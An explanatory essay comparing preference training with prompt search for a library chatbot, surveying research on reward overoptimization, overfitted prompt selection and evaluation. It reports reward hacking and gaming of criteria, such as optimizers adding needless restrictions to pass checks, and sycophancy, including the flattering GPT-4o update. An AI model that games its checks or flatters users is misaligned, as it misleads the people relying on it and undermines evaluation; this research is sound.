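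A reward model trained on human comparisons can also help with prompt search. The library can generate responses under a new prompt, score them with the reward model and average the scores, without asking anyone to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues chose GPT-3's opening text this way. Any errors in the reward model carry over to the average. Prompt utilities don't help training in return, because a high utility for prompt B doesn't identify which of B's responses to reinforce.

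### Choosing the next pair

Training can also be described as a dueling bandit with a context added. In each round, a request arrives, the system offers two options, and someone picks one.

| | Training | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The request | The request, which many methods ignore |
| Options | Every possible response | The candidate prompts |
| Feedback | A choice between two responses | A choice between two responses |
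| Result | A changed model | A chosen prompt |

Liu and colleagues distinguish between judgments from live users and from paid annotators. Both responses should be good when live users judge them, because the users have to read them, but a poor response does no harm with annotators if the system learns from the choice. In both cases, the method picks the first response by drawing one plausible reward function from those that fit the choices so far and taking the response it scores highest. For live users, it picks the second response by drawing another reward function and taking its top-scoring response, redrawing if the two responses are the same. For annotators, it picks the response whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain.

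Both rules also apply to prompts. Double Thompson sampling, which the Prompt Duel Optimizer uses, is designed for live users. In the library's eighth round, it paired B with C. The rule for annotators would have paired B with A, because B's win rate against A was the least certain, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with about 7 against C and D. The library should use the rule for live users while patrons are judging and could switch to the other if it hires annotators.

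Liu and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with language models of 1 to 6.9 billion weights. It needed a half to a fifth as many comparisons to reach the same win rates as a system that sampled both responses from the current model. The rule for live users produced the best responses during collection, and the rule for annotators produced the best final model. Choosing both responses purely for their uncertainty was worse on both measures. In most of these tests, a reward model picked the preferred response without random error, so the savings could be smaller with people.

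Prompt search can consider every prompt in its set, but no program can score every possible response. Liu and colleagues sampled a limited number of responses from the current model and chose the pair to compare from those. In one variant, they kept the language model fixed and improved only the reward model that selected among its responses. Results stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the fixed model rarely wrote anything better. A search over the library's four prompts would also stop improving once it had found the best of the four.

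### How far each can move the model

Suppose the library's original model gives a detailed answer to 10% of requests, and a detailed answer earns 0.4 more reward than a short one. Training with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 6:1, so the ideal trained model gives detailed answers about 86% of the time.

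Prompt search can't set the share of detailed answers directly; it can only choose among the shares its candidate prompts produce. Suppose one prompt asks for detail where it helps and produces 70% detailed answers, and another demands full details and produces 97%. The last column scores each option by training's objective, the average reward gained minus the KL penalty.

| | Detailed answers | Win rate against the original | Reward gained minus penalty |
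|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Prompt asking for detail where it helps | 70% | 55.9% | 0.137 |
| Ideal trained model | 86% | 57.5% | 0.145 |
| Prompt demanding full details | 97% | 58.6% | 0.138 |

Both prompts score close to the trained model on the objective that training maximizes, and one beats it on win rate because prompt search has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Training allows finer control. By changing β, the library could aim for any share between 10% and 100%, while these prompts offer only 70% or 97%. The library would also need about 2,760 comparisons to tell the two prompts apart. They would give the same kind of answer in 69% of comparisons, where patrons would choose at random, so the prompt demanding full details would win only 52.7% of the time.

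When there are only two kinds of answer, one well-chosen prompt can do nearly everything that training does. The gap grows when requests differ, because training can adjust the mix of answers separately for each kind of request. A prompt changes the mix for every kind of request at once, and the changes depend on how the model interprets the prompt's wording.

Training can also fail to make a rare response common. If the reference model gave detailed answers once in 100,000 requests, the same reward and the same β would raise that to only about once in 1,800. A plain instruction in the prompt might produce them nearly every time. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero after training.

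### Training and prompting as conditioning

The jump from 1 in 10 to 86% has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by multiplying its prior odds by the strength of the evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret KL-penalized training as a whole this way. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that a response is good, and the ideal trained model is the posterior.

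This view explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if the reward describes people's preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should keep a range of responses, and the penalty makes training update that range rather than reduce it to a single response.

Their view also separates choosing a target from reaching it. The library could reach the 86% without training by sampling answers from the original model, keeping every detailed one, and keeping a short one with probability exp(-4), or 1.8%. Whenever it rejected an answer, it would sample again. Of the kept answers, 86% would be detailed, and each request would take between eight and nine draws on average. Training does the extra work once, in advance, by changing the weights so that the first draw comes from roughly the right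 distribution.

Real training only approximates this target. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 work that builds on the same result, cautions that such limiting results only suggest what happens in practice. It also notes that stopping a run early often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty, although the formal result probably doesn't cover early stopping. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help with settings such as β.

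A prompt conditions the model more literally, because it is part of the text from which the model predicts each next token. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideally trained predictor as keeping a weighted mixture of all its training tasks. The prompt is evidence about which task applies. Prompt B gives more weight to continuations in which a helper lists steps and less to others.

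They tested this view on small networks trained to predict coin flips, where the coin's bias varied at random between sequences. The target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and an ordinary prompt was a short run of flips. After one head and seven tails, an ideal predictor puts the chance of heads on the next flip at exactly 20%, but it is still uncertain about the coin's bias. The networks got close to perfect predictions only with a soft prompt, a sequence of tuned numbers fed in where the embeddings of ordinary tokens would go. Even the best run of six actual flips left too much uncertainty about the bias.

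The second target was a coin that was equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time. No prompt worked, soft or otherwise, but retraining all the weights did. A prompt of mostly tails rules out the 80% coin, and a balanced one suggests a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a prompt can pick out one task from training but often can't produce a new mixture of tasks, or a task unlike any in training. Language models have seen so many kinds of text that it's hard to say what would count as new for them. A prompt that asks for steps for new patrons and one sentence for regulars is probably within reach, because plenty of ordinary writing follows instructions like that.

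Training and prompting both condition the model, but training conditions it on a score fitted to patrons' choices, while a prompt conditions it on words. Telling the model to "write the answer patrons would prefer" relies on what it has already learned about patrons, not on the library's comparisons. Those comparisons affect the result only when the library uses them to select or edit the prompt. A prompt also has no equivalent of β, and deleting the prompt restores the original model.

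A change in weights can sometimes reproduce the effect of a prompt. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) start from a proof that, for any one token, a particular weight change has exactly the same effect as an instruction in the prompt. The change differs from token to token, so they computed one fixed change that fits many examples as well as possible. They tested it on a Gemma model with a billion weights.

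| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction turned into weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

Converting a prompt into a fixed change to the model's weights loses none of the prompt's effect on arithmetic but a great deal of it on capitals. A fixed change evidently can't always reproduce an effect that depends on the rest of the text. Even a perfect conversion would only reproduce the prompt's effect, whereas training on comparisons can also produce behaviour that nobody has managed to describe.

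### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

Formal results show that how much a prompt can do depends on the transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that reads it. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. That transformer is specially constructed, so the theorem doesn't show what the library's own model can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for soft prompts, and also constructs small datasets that a given single-layer transformer can't memorize, however long the prompt is.

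Ordinary text prompts of a fixed length cannot produce every possible set of answers to a long enough list of questions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2^312 prompts of 20 tokens, while a list of 320 yes-or-no questions has 2^320 possible sets of answers. If the model always gives its most probable answer, each prompt produces one set, so prompts of that length can produce less than 1% of the sets.

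Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every task through text prompts of reasonable length. They also prove that a prompt much shorter than the task rarely makes a model succeed where it fails without one, and that a model given a prompt much longer than the task tends to give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

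Yu and colleagues also show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. This worst-case result doesn't rule out finding a good prompt for a library. Their more practical result is that the number of test questions has to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for performance on those questions to carry over to new ones. A long prompt that software has rewritten many times therefore needs a larger test than the library's one-line prompts.

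In experiments on real models, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (*What's the Magic Word?*, 2023) searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction after a Wikipedia passage. They could do this for the passage's real next token at least 97% of the time with prompts of at most ten tokens. Sometimes four tokens were enough to turn one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. But they fitted each prompt to a single passage and a single token, while a system prompt has to work for requests nobody has seen yet.

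Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, set a harder test. They asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. They counted a model as fully controllable if it could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of opening conversations. No model met this standard in five turns when the first request contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't.

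A model that can reach every level may still not produce the one requested. In a test of Qwen models given no examples, even the largest, with 14 billion weights, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. Larger models generally did better, and today's leading models are far larger than any of these. The library can expect a current model to follow a request for numbered steps, but it should measure how often the model does.

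Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, says that prompting searches the behaviours a fixed model can reach, while fine-tuning changes which behaviours it can reach. This rule is useful, but the example of the rare detailed answer shows that training with a strong penalty may change a model's behaviour less than a sentence of instructions would.

### One answer for everyone, or one for each patron

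Suppose 60% of patrons always want step-by-step answers and 40% always want short ones. Pooled comparisons show only that step-by-step answers win 60% of the time, and training on them with a small β produces a model that gives nearly everyone step-by-step answers. Pooled prompt search would likewise choose prompt B for everyone. But the library can easily store both prompts and choose between them for each conversation.

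| How the library picks the style | Patrons who get the style they want |
|---|---|
| Steps for everyone | 60% |
| At random, with steps 60% of the time | 52% |
| Whatever the patron chose last time, if 20% of choices are slips | 80% |
| A setting that the patron controls | 100% |

A single earlier choice helps a good deal here because the example assumes that the patron's tastes are fixed. If the same patron wants steps for reservations and a short answer for renewals, last week's choice is a poor guide to what they want now. Methods such as CODuel try to learn patterns like this from repeated choices.

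Training doesn't have to produce one answer for everyone either. Halpern and colleagues propose fitting several reward functions and training a separate model on each. They weight the functions so that, for any two responses, the total weight of the functions favouring one matches the share of people who prefer it. In the library's case, a function that favours steps would get a weight of 0.6 and one that favours short answers 0.4. They prove that a modest number of functions, proportional to 1/ε, is enough for an average squared error of ε. Finding a perfect match is NP-hard, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that remains. The resulting sets matched people's divided preferences better than the best possible single reward function that always picks the same winner from a given pair.

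The library would still have to decide which model answers which patron. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, letting users choose a model, or drawing a model at random according to the weights. The random draw preserves variety across many requests, but in the table it satisfies fewer patrons than giving everyone steps. Matching patrons to models requires the same information about each patron as matching them to prompts.

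Another option is to train one model on requests that include a note about the patron's taste. The utility r(x, y) depends on everything in x, including the note, so the same training can favour steps after one note and short answers after another. The comparisons must record who made them or what those people wanted. Because the note is part of the prompt, this option combines training with choosing prompt text.

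Halpern and colleagues keep the number of models small, partly because they worry that tailoring answers to each person could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. The same concern applies to choosing prompts for each user.

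## How each method goes wrong, and how to notice

Training and prompt search both pick whatever scores best on an estimate of what people like, so an option can win because the estimate is too high rather than because it is good. In training, pushing the score up can eventually make the responses worse, which is called overoptimization. Prompt search more often ends with a prompt that looks much better than it is.

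### When a better score means a worse response

A reward model learns from a limited sample of people's choices, so it scores some kinds of response too high. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If the library's reward model had the same flaw, training would fill the assistant's answers with apologies while the average reward went up.

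Simple random errors wouldn't have this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow bell curves, a response that scores x above average has an expected quality above average of

x × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, half of any improvement in the score is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Quality falls only if the errors are less well behaved, for example if the reward model badly misjudges the unusual responses that training favours.

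Gao and colleagues measured this fall in an experiment. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized against those models using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the optimization got stronger.

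If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d(a - b d)

PPO: d(a - b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, picking the best of 16 responses gains 0.99, the best of 1,400 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000.

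More comparisons and larger reward models both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. The library's 300 would therefore probably be too few to train one, although current models may need less data.

### Newer measurements

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion weights. The highest gain from best-of-n sampling grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend was similar when they added enough random noise to change a third of the labels.

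They also prove, in a simplified model, that the gain can't exceed

s √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, s is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and may do harm. If p is 0.01, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 17%. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model, so it is uncertain how closely real training would follow the same rule.

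The problem remains when an AI judge replaces a scalar reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), AI judges chose between newly written stories while DPO trained the writer on those choices. Some judges reasoned before answering and others answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but the direct judges' choices produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings.

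In one run, the writer's rating rose to 803 with a reasoning judge of 4 billion weights, then fell to 501. With a direct judge of the same size, it peaked at 961. A judge's accuracy on old responses therefore poorly predicts how well it will work in training. However, the gold model that produced the ratings was also a direct judge, which may have favoured judges of the same kind, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

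DPO can overoptimize even without a judge or separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in PPO also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods.

Collecting new comparisons as the model changes reduces overoptimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of labelling and training with small models. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

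All of these experiments used a model in place of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is too expensive and slow for tracking quality throughout a training run, and notes that nearly all earlier studies made the same substitution. It is well established that quality rises and then falls in these simulations, but much less certain when people would notice the decline.

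### How a slight preference for agreement grows

People's biases can also cause problems, even if the reward model learns their choices perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when annotators slightly prefer responses that agree with the user. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

Suppose a patron wrongly believes that a fine is a mistake. The library's original model agrees 10% of the time and corrects the patron the other 90% of the time. If people choose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons, that answer's reward is 0.2 higher. With a β of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, raising agreement from 10% to 45%. A very rare response stays rare under the same training, so the danger is greatest where the original model is already unsure.

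Shapira and colleagues tested several models and datasets and often found higher rewards for agreement. The size of the gap predicted how the model's behaviour would change. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than it was before training.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

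OpenAI believes that several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked useful alone. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

The new reward came from thumbs ratings of single responses, not from pairwise comparisons. But OpenAI's A/B tests before release included side-by-side preferences among other measures, and the users in those tests seemed to like the new model. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

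In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The users' preferences may have been genuine, but praise that is pleasant in one response can still be bad for someone who returns every day for advice. More votes of the same kind would have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model, without revealing the problem.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The prompt change was a temporary fix that left the unwanted training in place, while the rollback removed that training along with anything useful in the update.

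Both repairs are easier if someone has kept the earlier version. Saving an old prompt is trivial, but people often don't do it. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which developers didn't document 78% of their prompt changes.

### Prompts that game the criteria

Prompt search can also raise a score without improving the responses. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, where a prompt adds unnecessary restrictions because they make the test easier to pass. One task required at least 50 sentences, but TextGrad's rewritten prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts lowered a word limit from 300 to 200 or banned words that the task allowed.

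The count of such cases comes from GPT-4.1, which read each prompt alongside the criteria and looked for unnecessary restrictions on structure or format. It judged each prompt three times, and the majority verdict was used.

| Prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 12.8% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% |
| PrefPO | 37% |
| TextGrad | 86% |

No person checked the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which hadn't been optimized, and this suggests that its standard was strict. It flagged one of them for asking for an answer in English. The difference between the methods is therefore better evidence than the exact percentages. Some of the flagged restrictions are fairly harmless, such as aiming for 280 words when the limit is 300.

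Others could be harmful. If the library's criterion were "under 100 words", a rewritten prompt might limit every answer to 40 words. Every answer would pass, but patrons would get only half the steps. If patrons were the judges, a prompt could win by telling the assistant to compliment every question. That would repeat the GPT-4o problem, except that the flattery would come from a written instruction.

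### Winning by luck

A prompt can also win by luck. Suppose a model writes 50 new prompts for the library, all exactly as good as prompt B, and the library compares each with B on 20 requests. Each new prompt has a 2% chance of winning 15 or more of its 20 comparisons, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of the 50 will. On average, the prompt with the most wins will have won about 75% of its comparisons.

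| Equally good prompts | Comparisons for each | Total | Average win rate of the apparent best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 56% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 64% |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 92% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 75% |

In practice some prompts really are better, so the search can find an improvement, but the comparisons will exaggerate it. Suppose the true win rates against B average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Estimating each rate from twenty comparisons adds random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Squaring these gives a V of 25 and an E of 125, so by the formula for reward models only a sixth of the apparent advantage is real. The leader will win about 78% of its comparisons on average, but its true win rate will be about 55%.

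Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects public rankings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Its simulations of up to 50 versions show how this inflates the published score.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in real prompt optimizers by scoring the final prompts on 600 questions that the search had not used. The table shows the results for GEPA on two tasks, sorting questions by the type of answer they need and sorting bank customers' messages by topic. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

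| Starting prompt | Task | Questions used to select | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Questions | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Basic | Bank messages | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Already optimized | Questions | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimized | Bank messages | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Already optimized | Questions | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Already optimized | Bank messages | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

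The exaggeration matters most when the starting prompt is already good, because little real improvement is left to find, and it can even hide a loss. In another of Hu and Tang's experiments, a model repeatedly rewrote a good prompt and kept any version that did better on the same 16 questions. In the first four runs on question sorting, the apparent gain averaged 12.5 points, while accuracy on new questions fell by 2.2 points.

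Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt didn't reliably improve the final result. Selecting prompts with more questions produced better prompts in some experiments but made no difference in others, including those with GEPA.

A prompt with an inflated score can still be a good choice. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) found that accuracy was often 5–20% higher on the questions used in the search than on new questions, but most of its prompts still beat human-written ones. According to the paper, overfitting does less harm when it affects every candidate about equally, since the ranking can still be right.

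### Fresh comparisons and fresh judges

The remedy for luck is to test the finalist on comparisons that weren't used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise advises social scientists to choose a prompt on one set of labelled texts and report its accuracy on another. If the library compares its finalist with B on 100 new requests, a finalist that is no better than B will win 60 or more only about 3% of the time.

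Hu and Tang tried a small version of this check, scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 unused questions. The estimated gains were no longer too high on average, but a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points. A fresh test of this size is precise enough to reveal a false gain of 25 points, but not to confirm a real gain of 3 points.

People should compare outputs again at several stages of training, because the reward can keep rising after quality has started to fall. The library could save five versions of the model during training and have people compare each with the original 40 times. If all five were only as good as the original, the version with the most wins would, by chance, win about 59% of its comparisons on average, so the chosen version needs a separate final test. If the library had 300 comparisons in total, it would have 100 left for this test.

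Testing on new requests doesn't remove a judge's bias, so the final check should also use a new judge. Another AI judge with similar training may share the bias, so patrons or paid annotators are a better choice.

It may be possible to get some warning before training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, collect at least two human ratings for each of a few hundred responses and predict the gain in human-rated quality as

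A √K + B K

where K is again the KL divergence. A measures how closely the reward model's scores follow people's ratings, and a negative B means that the gain will start to level off. The forecasts were better than simpler ones on several datasets, but Choi and colleagues checked them only up to a K of 0.1. Raising the share of detailed answers from 10% to 86%, as in the library's earlier example, takes a K of about 1.6. The method is therefore useful for gentle optimization and can't predict where stronger training will start to do harm.

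### Tests for length, flattery and the unexpected

Some faults, such as padding, are common enough to test for directly. The library can compare the average length of responses before and after a change, and read a sample to see whether the extra words contain anything useful. But controlling length doesn't prevent other problems. In the 2024 experiments on DPO-type methods, overoptimization continued when training included a correction for length, and may have got worse.

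To test for flattery, the library could write questions that contain a false belief, such as "Renewals last six weeks, don't they?" when they last three. Because the right answer is known, a program or an AI judge can count how often the assistant agrees with the false belief. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with the usual 80% power would take about 200 such questions for each version. Before training, the library can also check whether the reward model scores agreeable answers higher than corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average difference between these scores predicts whether flattery will rise or fall when training is gentle. When training is strong, a few very high-scoring responses can reverse the prediction.

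These tests find only problems that someone has thought of, so an experienced librarian should also read the responses. If a fault appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one example. The library should decide beforehand that the librarian can stop a release because of doubts about it, even if patrons prefer the new version. OpenAI made a similar commitment after withdrawing its update.

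### What reading the prompt reveals

The librarian can read a prompt before anyone uses it, which isn't possible with a change to the weights. Reading it can reveal a 40-word limit, an instruction to praise patrons, an example left over from the search, or a request for information the assistant doesn't have. These problems are much easier to spot in a short prompt.

An instruction's effect is harder to predict from its text. In a blog post about the GPT-4o episode, the programmer Willison (2025) compared ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the Sunday repair. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later said the old instruction hadn't caused the problem, although it looked like an obvious cause. Other observers reported that the instruction had been there for much longer.

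A harmless-looking instruction can also have a bad effect. Prompt E tells the assistant to begin with the length of a renewal. If the assistant has no information that DVDs have a shorter renewal period than books, it may confidently give patrons the wrong length for a DVD renewal. The librarian would find this by trying the prompt on questions about DVDs, but could easily miss it by only reading the prompt.

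## Deciding between training and prompt search, or combining them

Few experiments have tested whether training or prompt search gives better answers when both use the same model and the same kind of preference data. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most direct comparisons. Its results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and earlier and AI judges decided every comparison.

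### Rewriting every request

Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) doesn't search for one system prompt. It rewrites each user's request before the model sees it.

1. Cheng and colleagues took about 14,000 requests from four public datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. People had judged about two thirds of the pairs, and GPT-4 had judged the rest.
2. ChatGPT read each request with both responses, compared them, and rewrote the request so that a model would be more likely to answer it in the preferred way.
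3. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to turn the original requests into the rewritten ones. In use, this rewriter sees only what the user typed.

BPO trains the weights of a model that rewrites requests and leaves the answering model unchanged, so Cheng and colleagues could use one rewriter with several closed models. For example, the rewriter might turn a library patron's "renew book?" into "Explain how to renew a library book, with the steps in order." GPT-4's responses to rewritten requests beat its responses to the originals by 10.1 percentage points (wins minus losses).

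The direct test used Vicuna, an open chat model, in two sizes. The table gives net win rates in points, averaged over four test sets with 732 requests in all.

| Comparison | 7B, GPT-4 judging | 13B, GPT-4 judging | 7B, Claude judging | 13B, Claude judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO against PPO | 13.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| BPO against DPO | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| PPO plus BPO against PPO | 14.8 | 12.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
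| DPO plus BPO against DPO | 12.8 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 14.0 |

With this many requests, chance could move each figure by about 8 points either way. BPO and DPO scored about the same, but either could be modestly better. The gain from adding BPO to DPO is more convincing, since it appeared with both judges at both model sizes.

The lead over PPO is probably due more to a weak PPO run. PPO made only one pass through its data and beat untrained Vicuna by 7.0 and 8.7 points, while DPO beat the same untrained model by 20.4 and 18.1.

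The preference data seemed to help. GPT-3.5 gained 22.0 points over the original requests when it answered versions that BPO had rewritten. The gain was 4.6 points when Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to improve the requests without preference data. But this second rewriter also hadn't been trained to rewrite requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Many of BPO's rewrites ask for more explanation or detail, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so human judges might have found smaller gains. The rewriter also sometimes mistakenly altered a passage that the user wanted summarized, or narrowed a general question to a specific one. For example, it might turn a request for books about Mercury into a request for books about the planet only.

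Later work has reused the rewriter for other purposes. For instance, *MAGA-Bench* (2026) used it to make prompts more varied when generating text for a test of AI-text detectors, but did not repeat the comparison with PPO and DPO.

### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

More recent experiments compare prompt search with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Their feedback is almost entirely task accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from human comparisons.

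*GEPA* (2025) introduced a prompt optimizer of the same name. A language model reads records of the system's attempts, including its reasoning and any error messages, and describes what went wrong. It then edits the prompt and tests the new version. GEPA keeps several prompts, each the best on some of the examples, and combines the lessons they contain.

GEPA scored higher than GRPO, even though GRPO trained on 24,000 attempts. Lee and colleagues reprint the scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

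| Task | Default prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against sources | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |

GRPO received only a score for each attempt, while GEPA had the advantage of more detailed feedback, such as which rule an answer had broken. A patron's choice alone doesn't provide such detail, so GEPA's lead might be smaller on the library's data.

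*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2026) found the two approaches much closer. It compared the prompt optimizer MIPROv2 with a version of GRPO training for systems that call a model several times. The comparison used two models with 8 billion weights on three tasks: sorting bank customers' messages, protecting private details, and finding the articles needed to check a claim.

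| Method | Average score | Time | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked to reason in steps | 66.3 | – | – |
| Prompt search | 70.0 | 1.4 hours | 1 |
| Training | 71.2 | 18.7 hours | 2 |
| Prompt search, then training | 73.4 | – | – |

Ziems and colleagues report gains over the original score of 6% from prompt search, 7% from training and 11% from both, or 3.7, 4.9 and 7.1 points. Prompt search got three quarters of the gain from training with about a twenty-seventh of the processor time. Doing both was best on average but not in every case. On the privacy task, one model scored 83.3 with training alone and 81.1 with both.

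### Alternating between the two

Ziems and colleagues set the prompt before training and left it unchanged. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, updated the prompts as the weights changed. Their method runs GEPA on the current model to get four or eight good prompts, trains the weights for six steps with those prompts, then runs GEPA again. In each training step, the model tries each problem eight times, dividing the attempts equally among the prompts.

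The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy at predicting what a program will output and at finding the articles needed to check a claim.

| Method | Program output | Finding articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Prompt search only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Training only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Prompt search once, then training | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Alternating | 43.7% | 22.9% |

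Here training beat prompt search by a wide margin, the reverse of the GEPA result. Longer training may explain much of the difference. When the methods were compared on the program task, training had used about 280,000 attempts, nearly twelve times as many as GRPO used in the GEPA experiments. The tasks also differ, but the results are consistent with prompt search improving quickly and then leveling off, while training starts slowly and eventually overtakes it.

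Run length may also explain why a prompt chosen before training helped Ziems and colleagues but not Tiwari and colleagues. Ziems and colleagues' training used about 36,000 attempts, so a good starting prompt still made a difference at the end. In Tiwari and colleagues' longer runs, the model eventually learned the same things through training alone, even when the initial prompt search had a much larger budget.

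Alternating also needed less data. It reached the best score of training alone in a third as many steps on both tasks in the table, and in about 30% fewer steps on mathematics. Even including the extra attempts GEPA makes, the total number of attempts was 51% lower on the first two tasks and 16% lower on mathematics. The proportion of time saved was smaller, because each step took about twice as long on the program task.

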